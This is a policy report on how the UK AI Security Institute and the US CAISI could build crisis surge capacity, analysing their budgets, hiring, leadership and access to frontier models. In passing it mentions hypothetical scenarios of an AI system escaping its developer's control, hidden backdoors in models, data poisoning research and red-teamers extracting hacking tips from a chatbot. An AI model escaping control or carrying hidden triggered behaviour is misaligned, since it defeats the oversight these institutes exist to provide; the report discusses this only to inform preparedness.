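# How small government AI institutes could scale up in a crisis

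## What the institutes do and what a surge means

A few governments employ small teams of scientists to test what the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, can do, especially whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The two leading teams are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Together they have much of the civilian capacity to test frontier models. If an AI system caused a national emergency, their governments would want far more work from them within days than they produce in a normal month.

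Both institutes grew out of worries about AI in 2023. That year, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that AI systems could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026, as Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recount in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. Governments had few means of checking such a claim, because the people who understood the models worked for the companies that made them. Rishi Sunak's government set up AISI in November 2023, the month of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Joe Biden's administration created the American counterpart, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In autumn 2026 it took its third name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of its official NIST web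 page. This report calls it CAISI throughout.

Much of AISI's ordinary work is running structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Its staff test leading models before companies release them and again afterwards. The AI Security Institute's website lists the questions behind the tests, including how much a model can help with a cyberattack, whether it can copy itself without human help, and how well its safety features prevent misuse. AISI's staff also write software to build the tests. Several other national institutes and independent testers use Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for evaluations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, a commentary for Tech Policy Press.

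Staff pass what they learn to ministers. On 30 November 2026, at the Prime Minister's request, AISI published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, in which its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed him on the growing risks. The same day, Burnham read a parliamentary committee their conclusion that AI may outrun people's ability to supervise and control it if development continues as it is. The directors had added that they remained highly uncertain, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

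CAISI does similar work but focuses more on industry and foreign rivals. NIST describes it as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also examines foreign systems for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger can switch on. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. It also has a duty to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which has no parallel in AISI's account of its own work.

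### No power to give orders

Neither institute can order a company to do anything. AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only new legislation would change this. CAISI works through voluntary agreements and standards. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars itself, publishes the data and prescribes national standards.

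The weakness showed in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days. It is less clear how much access AISI lost in between. Ministers never confirmed a general loss, but AISI wrote that month that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models again. He did not promise that this would last, saying, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

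An institute that finds something alarming can tell the company, its government and, if its government allows it, the public, but only other parts of the state can compel the company to act. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report by LawAI, a legal research organisation, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes an imagined crisis in which a commercial model starts revealing classified facts about US satellites. In that scenario, the Department of Defense obtains the legal orders that shut off access to the model, and AI specialists then work with the company on the model's weights and logs.

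Hiring more testers in an emergency would not give an institute more authority. A government could triple the staff of either institute in a week and still need a company's consent to examine the model at issue.

### From emergency preparedness to surge capacity

In an early statement of the problem, Wasil and colleagues defined AI emergency preparedness as the ability to detect and prepare for time-sensitive national security threats relating to AI. They worked through three hypothetical cases: an AI system escapes its developer's control while speeding up AI research, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights, and the safeguards on a publicly released model fail and it helps people make biological weapons. For each, they asked how the US government would find out, who would report it upward, and what anyone could do about it.

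The paper identifies gaps at each stage. Under the executive order then in force, a company that noticed a dangerous capability outside a formal safety test had no duty to report it. An official who heard of it might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why an AI system that is good at AI research counts as a security threat. Officials had only recently begun to think about many of these cases, so they had done little planning. Its ten recommendations include an AI emergency preparedness office, hotlines with trained staff, government auditors inside the companies, and regular drills.

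In the first case, Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to halt development of the system, secure its weights and convene AI and national security experts, all within 48 hours of the warning signs. They said much less about where the experts would come from. Their biological weapons case assumes a US institute with about 20 scientists working on weapons risks alone. The real centre had slightly over 20 staff in total when LawAI and IAPS looked at it in 2025.

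Some of what they asked for has begun to appear, mostly in Britain. In October 2026 Narayan announced that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital department would "develop robust ways" to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that act on their own (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). In November Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). These steps are still some way from a plan that staff have rehearsed. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the October package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The American changes have mostly concerned who directs CAISI,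 which by November 2026 had no permanent head and was reporting informally to a White House office.

The LawAI and IAPS report covers staffing, which Wasil and colleagues had left open. It focuses on surge capacity, the skilled work an organization can deliver beyond its normal output within days or weeks of a crisis.

Under that definition, moving AISI's researchers from a long project to an emergency is not a surge, because the institute's total output stays the same. Permanent growth is not a surge either, because it raises the institute's normal output, along with its wage bill. New staff also count only once they start doing useful work. LawAI found that even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months, so someone CAISI requested on the first day of a six-week crisis would arrive after it had ended. Planning a surge therefore means choosing, vetting and training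 people before anyone needs them.

### Four things that can run short

Staff are the obvious constraint. They design and run the tests, judge whether a bad score means the model lacks an ability or the test was flawed, and explain their conclusions to officials. This work takes more than machine learning skill. Wasil and colleagues stressed that threat modelling (working out how an attacker would proceed) and forecasting capabilities are separate skills.

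Money pays for staff, outside contractors and computing, but these take very different amounts of time to obtain. A government can sign a contract for computing time much faster than it can recruit and vet a scientist.

Compute, the hardware and time needed to run or test models, limits how many tests can run at once. When a company hosts the model, its machines may do much of the computing. If thieves have spread a model's weights online, or a foreign developer has published them, an institute needs its own hardware to study the model independently. AISI has priority access to the UK's publicly funded AI supercomputers for this kind of work.

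The last input is access to the model, which money cannot reliably buy. The most informative tests need the version that the company uses internally, ideally with the safeguards off, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them. Wasil and colleagues doubted in 2024 that the institutes would reliably get this access, because companies gave it voluntarily. The agreements in both countries are still voluntary.

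Staff, budget, computers and access to models mostly cannot substitute for one another. During the 17 days in 2026 when a developer withheld a model, AISI still had its staff, budget and computers, but they could not make up for the missing model.

### The case for planning a surge

LawAI and IAPS's first argument is about cost. Leading AI researchers can earn seven- or even eight-figure packages, while federal pay stops at six figures. Two hundred specialists at a million dollars each would cost $200 million a year, twenty times CAISI's annual allocation of $10 million. This is a good reason not to keep enough staff for the worst week all year round, but a weaker reason not to grow from twenty people to sixty. AISI has also recruited more than 100 technical staff on salaries below the private sector's, which weakens the argument somewhat.

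Their second argument is that AI changes quickly, and the people who understand the newest systems are mostly those building them. Frontier companies employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, and a specialist who spends five years in government may lose touch with the systems most likely to be at the centre of a crisis. This seems right, and it would hold even if government paid market rates.

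Third, different crises need different experts, and a government that fills permanent posts now has to guess which kind of crisis will come. LawAI and IAPS sort the experts into eight types and name the types that each of seven imagined crises would require. Their lists only partly support the argument. Model evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) is on all seven lists, and foundational safety research is on six. Four types, including data forensics and defence against attacks on the model itself, are on four lists each. Risk governance is on one, and security for applications built on top of models is on none. The crises are invented, so the lists show only what practitioners expect. Still, they suggest that evaluators, whom the institutes already employ, are worth keeping permanently, and that the case for calling people in is strongest for types that only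 some crises need.

The remaining argument for a surge is speed, but a surge is fast only if it is prepared in advance. Otherwise, new staff have to be hired through the same slow routes as everyone else. There is also a political reason specific to the United States, where federal workforce cuts and a hiring freeze (with exemptions for national security) made large permanent growth unlikely in 2025, whatever its merits.

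### The case for permanent staff first

The objection to bringing in outsiders is that a small permanent staff cannot absorb them. In a crisis, the permanent staff would have to choose the outsiders, get them access to systems, give each of them a task that matters, and check the results before they reach a minister, while they are already at their busiest.

In an invented example, a core team of 20 people adds 10 newcomers, each of whom does half a colleague's work in the first weeks and takes up a quarter of a colleague's time. Each newcomer adds a net quarter of a person's work, so the team's output rises from 20 to 22.5, or about 12%, while headcount rises by 50%. If each newcomer took up half a colleague's time, output would not rise. If the newcomers had trained with the team beforehand, did 90% of a colleague's work and needed only a tenth of a colleague's time, output would rise to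 28.

Much of the evidence for this objection comes from LawAI and IAPS themselves. Officials told them that roles such as project management and leadership are hard to fill with temporary staff. In a crisis that spans fields such as AI and biology, specialists need a shared technical language, which typically takes far longer to develop than a crisis lasts. Hiring managers often lack the knowledge to judge candidates. Quick hires also don't necessarily stay. The Department of Homeland Security recruited about 50 people for its AI Corps in a 2024 sprint, and a number have since left. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing about Britain, call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them.

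The strength of the objection depends on the size of the core staff and how easily the crisis work can be divided. A capable outsider could quickly learn to run an existing set of tests on a newly stolen model. But deciding whether a power company should switch off an AI system that may contain a backdoor requires people who already know the operators and agencies involved. AISI could probably take in ten outsiders without much strain. At CAISI's 2025 size, ten more people would increase the staff by nearly half, and in that case the objection seems right about what should come first.

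LawAI and IAPS do not really dispute this. They call permanent capacity important, and they describe investment in the government's ability to hire as essential to several of their other proposals, including a reserve corps of experts on standby. One of their interviewees said the cyber agencies were acutely short of people who could manage projects spanning AI and cybersecurity. Such managers are an obvious early hire for a small institute that expects to call on outsiders, because the outsiders would report to them.

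## Staff and money at the UK AI Security Institute

DSIT (2026) reported in its annual accounts that AISI had more than 100 technical staff by the end of March 2026. The institute had about 30 in 2024. Those rounded figures imply a net gain of three to five people a month. AISI was trying to grow throughout, so this rate is a fair guide to how fast it adds people through ordinary hiring.

The institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, led the taskforce and was still AISI's chair in July 2026. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, the institute originated in a Downing Street meeting where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. When the institute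 took its present name in 2025, the technology secretary set out a narrower focus, listing chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025, *Letter AI Security Institute*).

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Andy Burnham abolished the department on his first day as Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, then took over responsibility for the institute, as set out in its *Machinery of Government changes*.

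The New York Times put AISI's total staff at roughly 100 in May 2026, but AISI counts more than 100 technical staff alone and also has policy, operations and strategy teams, so the total must be higher. Some staff are secondees, whom other employers have lent to AISI for a fixed period. DSIT credited an Expert Exchange Programme and a new AI recruitment function with bringing outside specialists into the department as a whole, but AISI doesn't separate employees from secondees and contractors when it describes its own workforce. The split matters for a surge because a secondee's employer may want that person back during the same crisis.

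### What the budget buys

The AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million per financial year. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the government allotted it £240 million in the June 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years. The two figures probably describe much the same money, since £240 million would last just over three and a half years at £66 million a year. The New York Times reported a larger figure, £360 million of government backing, without saying which years it covered.

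Salaries probably take up a modest share of the annual budget. If 100 technical staff all earned £145,000, the maximum below senior leadership, they would cost about £16.7 million a year including employer pension contributions, or a quarter of the budget. Employer taxes and non-technical teams would add to the bill, but most technical staff earn less than the maximum.

A shortage of money probably isn't what keeps the technical staff near 100. An extra £10 million a year would pay for 60 more people even at the top salary. It would be harder to find 60 people with the right skills who would accept that salary.

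The October 2026 Budget gave AISI an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years this covers, although it specified three years for new money for another institute on the same list. The £120 million would raise AISI's annual budget by £40 million, or about 60%, if spread over three years, and would nearly triple it if spent in one. The money is for testing, research and technical standards, which are the institute's ordinary work, so it looks like permanent growth rather than a reserve for emergencies.

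The Budget gave emergency money to bodies other than AISI. It included £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The Treasury also announced a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab. Both will probably compete with AISI for some scarce specialists, at least at first.

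### Recruitment and pay

AISI describes itself as "a startup in the government", meaning that it combines the state's authority with the private sector's expertise and agility. Its pay is the clearest sign of this. AISI's August 2026 advertisement for a programme manager to work with its cyber researchers, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), lists five pay levels, from £65,000 to £145,000. Each salary combines a base with a "technical allowance". At the top level the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, which nearly doubles what the institute could otherwise offer. The job is outside the civil service's pay framework for digital and data specialists. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base.

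This pay is high for a civil servant but very low for a leading AI researcher. According to the New York Times, many of AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some of them called a "tour of duty". Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was expected to reach $900 billion soon.

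People on tours of duty eventually leave, but AISI's account of its staff does not give a turnover rate. If technical staff stayed two years on average, an institute with 100 of them would have to replace about 50 a year, or four a month, to stay the same size. That is about as many people as AISI has been adding each month, after subtracting departures.

Applicants for the August job faced a written application, a screening interview, a take-home test and three further interviews, the last with senior leaders. The successful candidate then needed security clearance, for which people should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. These steps make sense for hiring long-term staff, but managers could hardly run them during the first week of an emergency.

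AISI says its technical staff come from leading industry, academic and non-profit laboratories, but does not give the share from each. The New York Times reports that some also come from intelligence agencies. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Adam Beaumont, the director in 2025, had been the chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In an emergency, people with these careers would often know whom to call at a company or an agency, though their ties to the companies could also create conflicts of interest.

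### What the staff are already doing

By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*), a little more than one a month since it opened. Urgent tests can be much faster than this average suggests. In April 2026 AISI released its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, six days after Anthropic announced it. That spring, AISI's specialists in breaking safeguards got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Both cases suggest that AISI could work quickly in a crisis, but the staff already had their tools and access to the models, and they may have started on Mythos before the announcement.

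Testing is only part of the workload. In 2025 AISI's researchers published a study of how AI persuades people, with more than 76,000 participants, and studied with Anthropic how small amounts of corrupted training data can plant hidden behaviour in a model. With Grey Swan, a security company, they found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. The institute maintains several software tools besides Inspect and runs crisis exercises with national security officials. It also funds outside research, and its scientists mentor academics on about 60 projects in a £27 million programme on alignment, or how to make AI systems behave as intended, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

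AISI does not publish team sizes, so any figure for how many of these people a director could move to an emergency is an estimate. It gives seven examples of its research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control (how to oversee AI systems that may be misaligned), autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. If 100 technical staff were spread evenly across the seven, each area would have about 14 people. An emergency involving an AI system that hacks other computers would first need the cyber, safeguards and autonomy researchers, or about 43 people. The control researchers would probably help too, bringing the total to about 57.

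The true number could be quite different from this estimate, but AISI would probably face the same problem either way. The people it would move first are the ones who test new models before release. If all of them worked on the emergency, that testing would stop just when ministers most wanted to know whether the next model had the same fault.

AISI could much more easily pause its studies of persuasion and societal resilience, or its mentoring of outside academics, and a pause of a few weeks would do little harm. However, this would mostly free people with the wrong expertise. A researcher who studies political persuasion could take over some of the data analysis and check results, but couldn't lead an investigation of a cyberattack. I'd guess AISI could put 30 or 40 useful people on a cyber emergency for a few weeks, and fewer on a biological one, while keeping a reduced testing service.

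The cyber team also has little spare capacity. AISI warned in the August advert that the team would have to move faster and deliver more complex evaluations over the next twelve months. The new programme manager will plan its projects, clear obstacles and deal with government partners on technical matters, which should make it easier to bring in outsiders during a crisis.

### Senior staff, the budget calendar and access to models

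A few people hold the relationships AISI depends on, and its leadership has changed quickly. Beaumont wrote in December 2025 that he had joined only a few months earlier. By September 2026 Henry de Zoete was director, and by November he shared the role with Nate Burnikell. In September the government also appointed Leung both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In an emergency, both bodies would need her at the same time.

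Even routine requests can wait weeks for a reply. In July 2026 a committee of MPs asked to meet the institute. On 7 September it complained to de Zoete that nobody had confirmed the request until that week (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The summer's reorganisation may explain the delay better than workload does.

The reorganisation carries risks. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, told peers that the new arrangements would take 12 months to settle, long enough for three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported. But AISI now sits closer to the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office is also placing the government's recruitment and security vetting services in a new agency within its own group, which might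 make it easier to speed up recruitment and vetting for AISI in an emergency.

The budget calendar is a bigger problem before a crisis than during one. The extra £120 million came sixteen months after the Spending Review, but ministers can find money faster when they have to. Preparations such as training days for outside experts, standby contracts and rehearsals lack that urgency. They have to compete with tests of the next model for the ordinary budget, and managers can always postpone them.

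Access to models is the weakness AISI can do least about. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos. Five months later Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The White House's request that US agencies go first may be repeated, since an American official called it the policy for "every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and de Zoete told MPs that the institute's relationships let it test models representing industry-wide jumps in capability.

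When testing resumed in October, the models tested included Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Narayan said the government had worked with the White House to keep this access, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. In practice, then, AISI needs Washington's consent as well as the companies'. Even when AISI has access to a model, its researchers do not learn how the company trained it.

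The hardest case would be an emergency that began with an unreleased American model. US agencies would want to examine it first, and AISI's staff might have to wait or study the most similar open-weight model instead. They are partly prepared for this, because the cyber team has measured how far the leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking ability.

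## Staff, money and leadership at the US centre

American agencies now expect to examine new American models before AISI does. CAISI, the civilian centre among those agencies, is much smaller than AISI and has much less money. Since fiscal 2024, Congress has allowed it up to $10 million a year from NIST's research budget. For fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), negotiators in Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and let it spend up to $10 million of that on CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*. Federal Budget IQ quotes the wording, which sets a minimum for NIST's AI research but only a maximum for CAISI.

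### Reconciling the budget figures

Some accounts put CAISI's 2026 budget at about $15 million because they include part of a loan. In July 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal agencies' computing projects, lent the centre another $10 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, spreads the loan evenly over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which adds $5 million to each year's $10 million.

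Agencies usually have to repay the fund within five years. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, found that NIST had by then received almost 60% of the loan (roughly $6 million) and repaid 20% (roughly $2 million). They could not tell which account the repayments came from. If NIST takes them from CAISI's allocation, the centre will have less than $10 million a year to spend once the loan runs out.

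Comparisons with Britain's AISI also vary because there are two figures for CAISI's funding, $10 million and $15 million. The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) puts CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. At about $1.30 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is $86 million, nearly nine times $10 million and nearly six times $15 million.

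CAISI cannot spend any of the larger sums being cited. The Trump administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, with $11 million as a base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, both of which were much better at large-scale cyberattacks than earlier models. Congress often ignores such requests. For 2026, the administration wanted to cut NIST's budget by almost a third, and Congress refused.

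A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations bill. The House science committee approved the act unanimously on 25 June 2026. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks $20 million is too little. He and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan had proposed $100 million in their draft of a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act.

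Accounts differ on what happened when Obernolte tried to put the $100 million into the smaller bill. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he offered an amendment at the committee's meeting and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the same account. Transformer, relying on two unnamed sources, reported that a procedural rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them, because the House Appropriations Committee had set a ceiling of $20 million. Obernolte probably did offer and withdraw the amendment, since Roll Call quotes him explaining the withdrawal, but the ceiling may well be the reason he gave up. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he favoured a higher figure but did not want it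 to endanger the bill.

### Appropriations in December 2026

In early December 2026 CAISI was still running on fiscal 2026 funding. Trump signed a stopgap law on 2 September that kept the government open until 11 December, and by 30 November none of the twelve spending bills for fiscal 2027 had become law, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The House had passed three and the Senate none. The bill that covers NIST had not got past committee. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version by 32 votes to 28 in May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026), and Senate appropriators released theirs only on 12 November.

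The most likely outcome was another stopgap. The White House budget office asked for one lasting until 31 March, with exceptions for programmes that could not manage on 2026 funding. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, lists exceptions for areas including NASA's Moon programme, submarines and missile defence, but none for CAISI. Some Democrats wanted a shorter stopgap. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) explains that this would give their party more influence over the final bills, because it will control both chambers from January.

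If a stopgap funded CAISI at a rate of $10 million a year until the end of March, the centre would have spent about $5 million by halfway through the fiscal year. If Congress then granted the full $27 million, the centre would have $22 million for the remaining six months. It could hardly hire fast enough to use that well, so a large part would have to go to contractors and computing unless Congress let NIST carry the money into the next year.

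Congress may also fail to agree on funding. A lapse in December would be the third of the year, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). In a lapse, agencies generally send home staff whose work does not protect life or property. NIST could probably justify keeping CAISI's testers at work during an AI emergency, but somebody would have to make that case in the emergency's first days.

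### What the money buys

IFP's cost model can convert these sums into staff numbers. It starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and the other costs of employing someone at NIST, which gives about $350,000 per person. Another 10% for other overhead brings this to $385,000. Outside contracts and grants add 10% of the $385,000 and compute adds 8% of it, so each member of staff costs about $454,000 a year.

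The table divides each budget by that figure. The results are illustrative. IFP itself says a flat salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior technical staff.

| Annual budget | What it is | Staff it would support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Allocation for fiscal 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, with a year's share of the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | Limit in the House bill | 44 |
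| $27 million | White House request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a fully equipped centre | 185 |
| $100 million | Draft Great American AI Act | 220 |

IFP reached its figure of $84 million by estimating the cost of the tasks that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan assigned to CAISI. The two largest costs are developing evaluations and standards, at $24.6 million, and running evaluations while monitoring the field, at $13.7 million. A $26 million version of the centre could run basic evaluations and set baseline standards but would have little time for industry or foreign partners. The White House request is therefore close to what IFP regards as the minimum.

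Egan and colleagues drew up their own budget, which came to $59.2 million for 100 staff. Their cost per employee, $342,000, is almost the same as IFP's, but they set aside $20 million, a third of their total, for contracts, grants, events and travel. Contracts and grants take under a tenth of IFP's budget. The larger share looks wiser for a body that might have to grow within days, because a centre that already pays outside laboratories and testers can ask them for more in an emergency. On IFP's percentages, a $10 million CAISI would have only about $850,000 a year for contracts and $680,000 for compute.

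NIST does not give a staff count on CAISI's official page. The best direct count is from 2025, when LawAI and IAPS put it at slightly over 20. Transformer wrote that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI in 2026. If AISI has 100 to 120 people, CAISI has fewer than 33 to 40. CAISI has lost people since then, according to the Associated Press. A total in the twenties is consistent with the 2025 count and a $10 million budget, though CAISI could have more staff if some are on loan from other agencies and do not appear in its budget.

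With so few people, the centre cannot have much depth in any one subject. Egan and colleagues propose giving CAISI ten cyber specialists and ten biologists, about as many people as it now has in total. But Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI.

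### Who wants to pay for more

Almost nobody in Washington argues in public that CAISI has enough money. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Obernolte in July 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said attracting very able people for tours of duty takes money. Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million.

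OpenAI also wants a stronger centre, and its *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* calls for permanent authorisation and funding, flexible hiring powers and access to classified computers. The company would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models independently but leave developers to decide whether to release them. OpenAI would gain from that arrangement, because a respected government tester would lend its models credibility without being able to stop their release. Its recommendations are still sensible, and they largely match those of IFP and Egan and colleagues, who have no models to sell.

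The administration could move some money to CAISI even if Congress does nothing. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that roughly 70% of it is flexible. Under the 2026 spending deal, agencies need Congress's approval to cut a programme's staff or funding by more than 5%. On a simple reading, NIST could take up to 5% from each of its other flexible programmes without approval, for a total of at most about $38 million. It would never take that much in practice, but a quarter of that amount would double CAISI's budget. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically tens of millions of dollars a year, which IFP suggests using for surge capacity. Other agencies could also pay CAISI for evaluations.

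A determined Commerce Secretary could probably double the centre's budget in an emergency without a vote in Congress. Doubling its staff would take much longer because federal hiring is slow. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that a frightening incident might produce sudden interest in "beefing up CAISI". If Congress waits for such an incident before providing more money, the centre will receive it when it is least able to spend it on staff.

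### Two directors gone in four months

CAISI's staff spent 2025 facing the administration's proposed cut to NIST. Its leaders have changed even faster than AISI's. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop*. A Commerce Department official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary.

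In July the department said it expected to name a new CAISI director in the coming weeks, but in November there still wasn't one. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who became director of NIST on 30 June, has also been acting head of CAISI. In an emergency he would have to negotiate with the AI companies, brief the White House and choose outside experts, while also managing the whole measurement agency and deciding which other parts of it should lend people and money.

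### The June order and the halt in publishing

In an executive order on advanced AI signed on 2 June 2026, Trump told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The three also decide when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. This leaves CAISI with the unclassified testing, which was already its role under its mission statement. In a cyber emergency the most sensitive testing would therefore probably happen elsewhere, and CAISI's staff could help only if they had clearances and somewhere secure to work.

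That account of the order comes from the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd, a Republican, wrote to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on 30 June about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. He argued that open findings help independent testers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Transformer also dated the halt to June and attributed it to the administration. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.

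The halt was not complete, at least at first. In July NIST published a joint assessment with AISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST's page for the centre also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released on 16 June, so CAISI must have finished that assessment around the time of the reported order or later.

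In August, Democrats on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party made a narrower complaint (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Their senior member, Ro Khanna, wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, though under the AI Action Plan it was supposed to publish such evaluations where appropriate. By November the Associated Press was reporting more broadly that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The most likely explanation is that officials restricted some kinds of report in June and more by the autumn, but no official has explained the policy in public.

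The halt on publishing makes a surge harder, because an outside expert who has already read CAISI's methods and past results could start useful work sooner than one who has to learn them in the first week of a crisis. The halt may also hurt recruitment, since many researchers accept lower pay partly for the chance to publish.

### Closer to the White House

In October, CNA, citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently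 been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics worry that political appointees will alter or suppress findings to please an industry that the administration has mostly left to police itself. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to carry out policy in the public interest. The worry is reasonable, because the administration has already removed one director within days and limited what the centre publishes. An institute would be much less useful in a crisis if people suspected that its warnings had been edited for political reasons, because the public and foreign governments would need to know quickly whom to believe.

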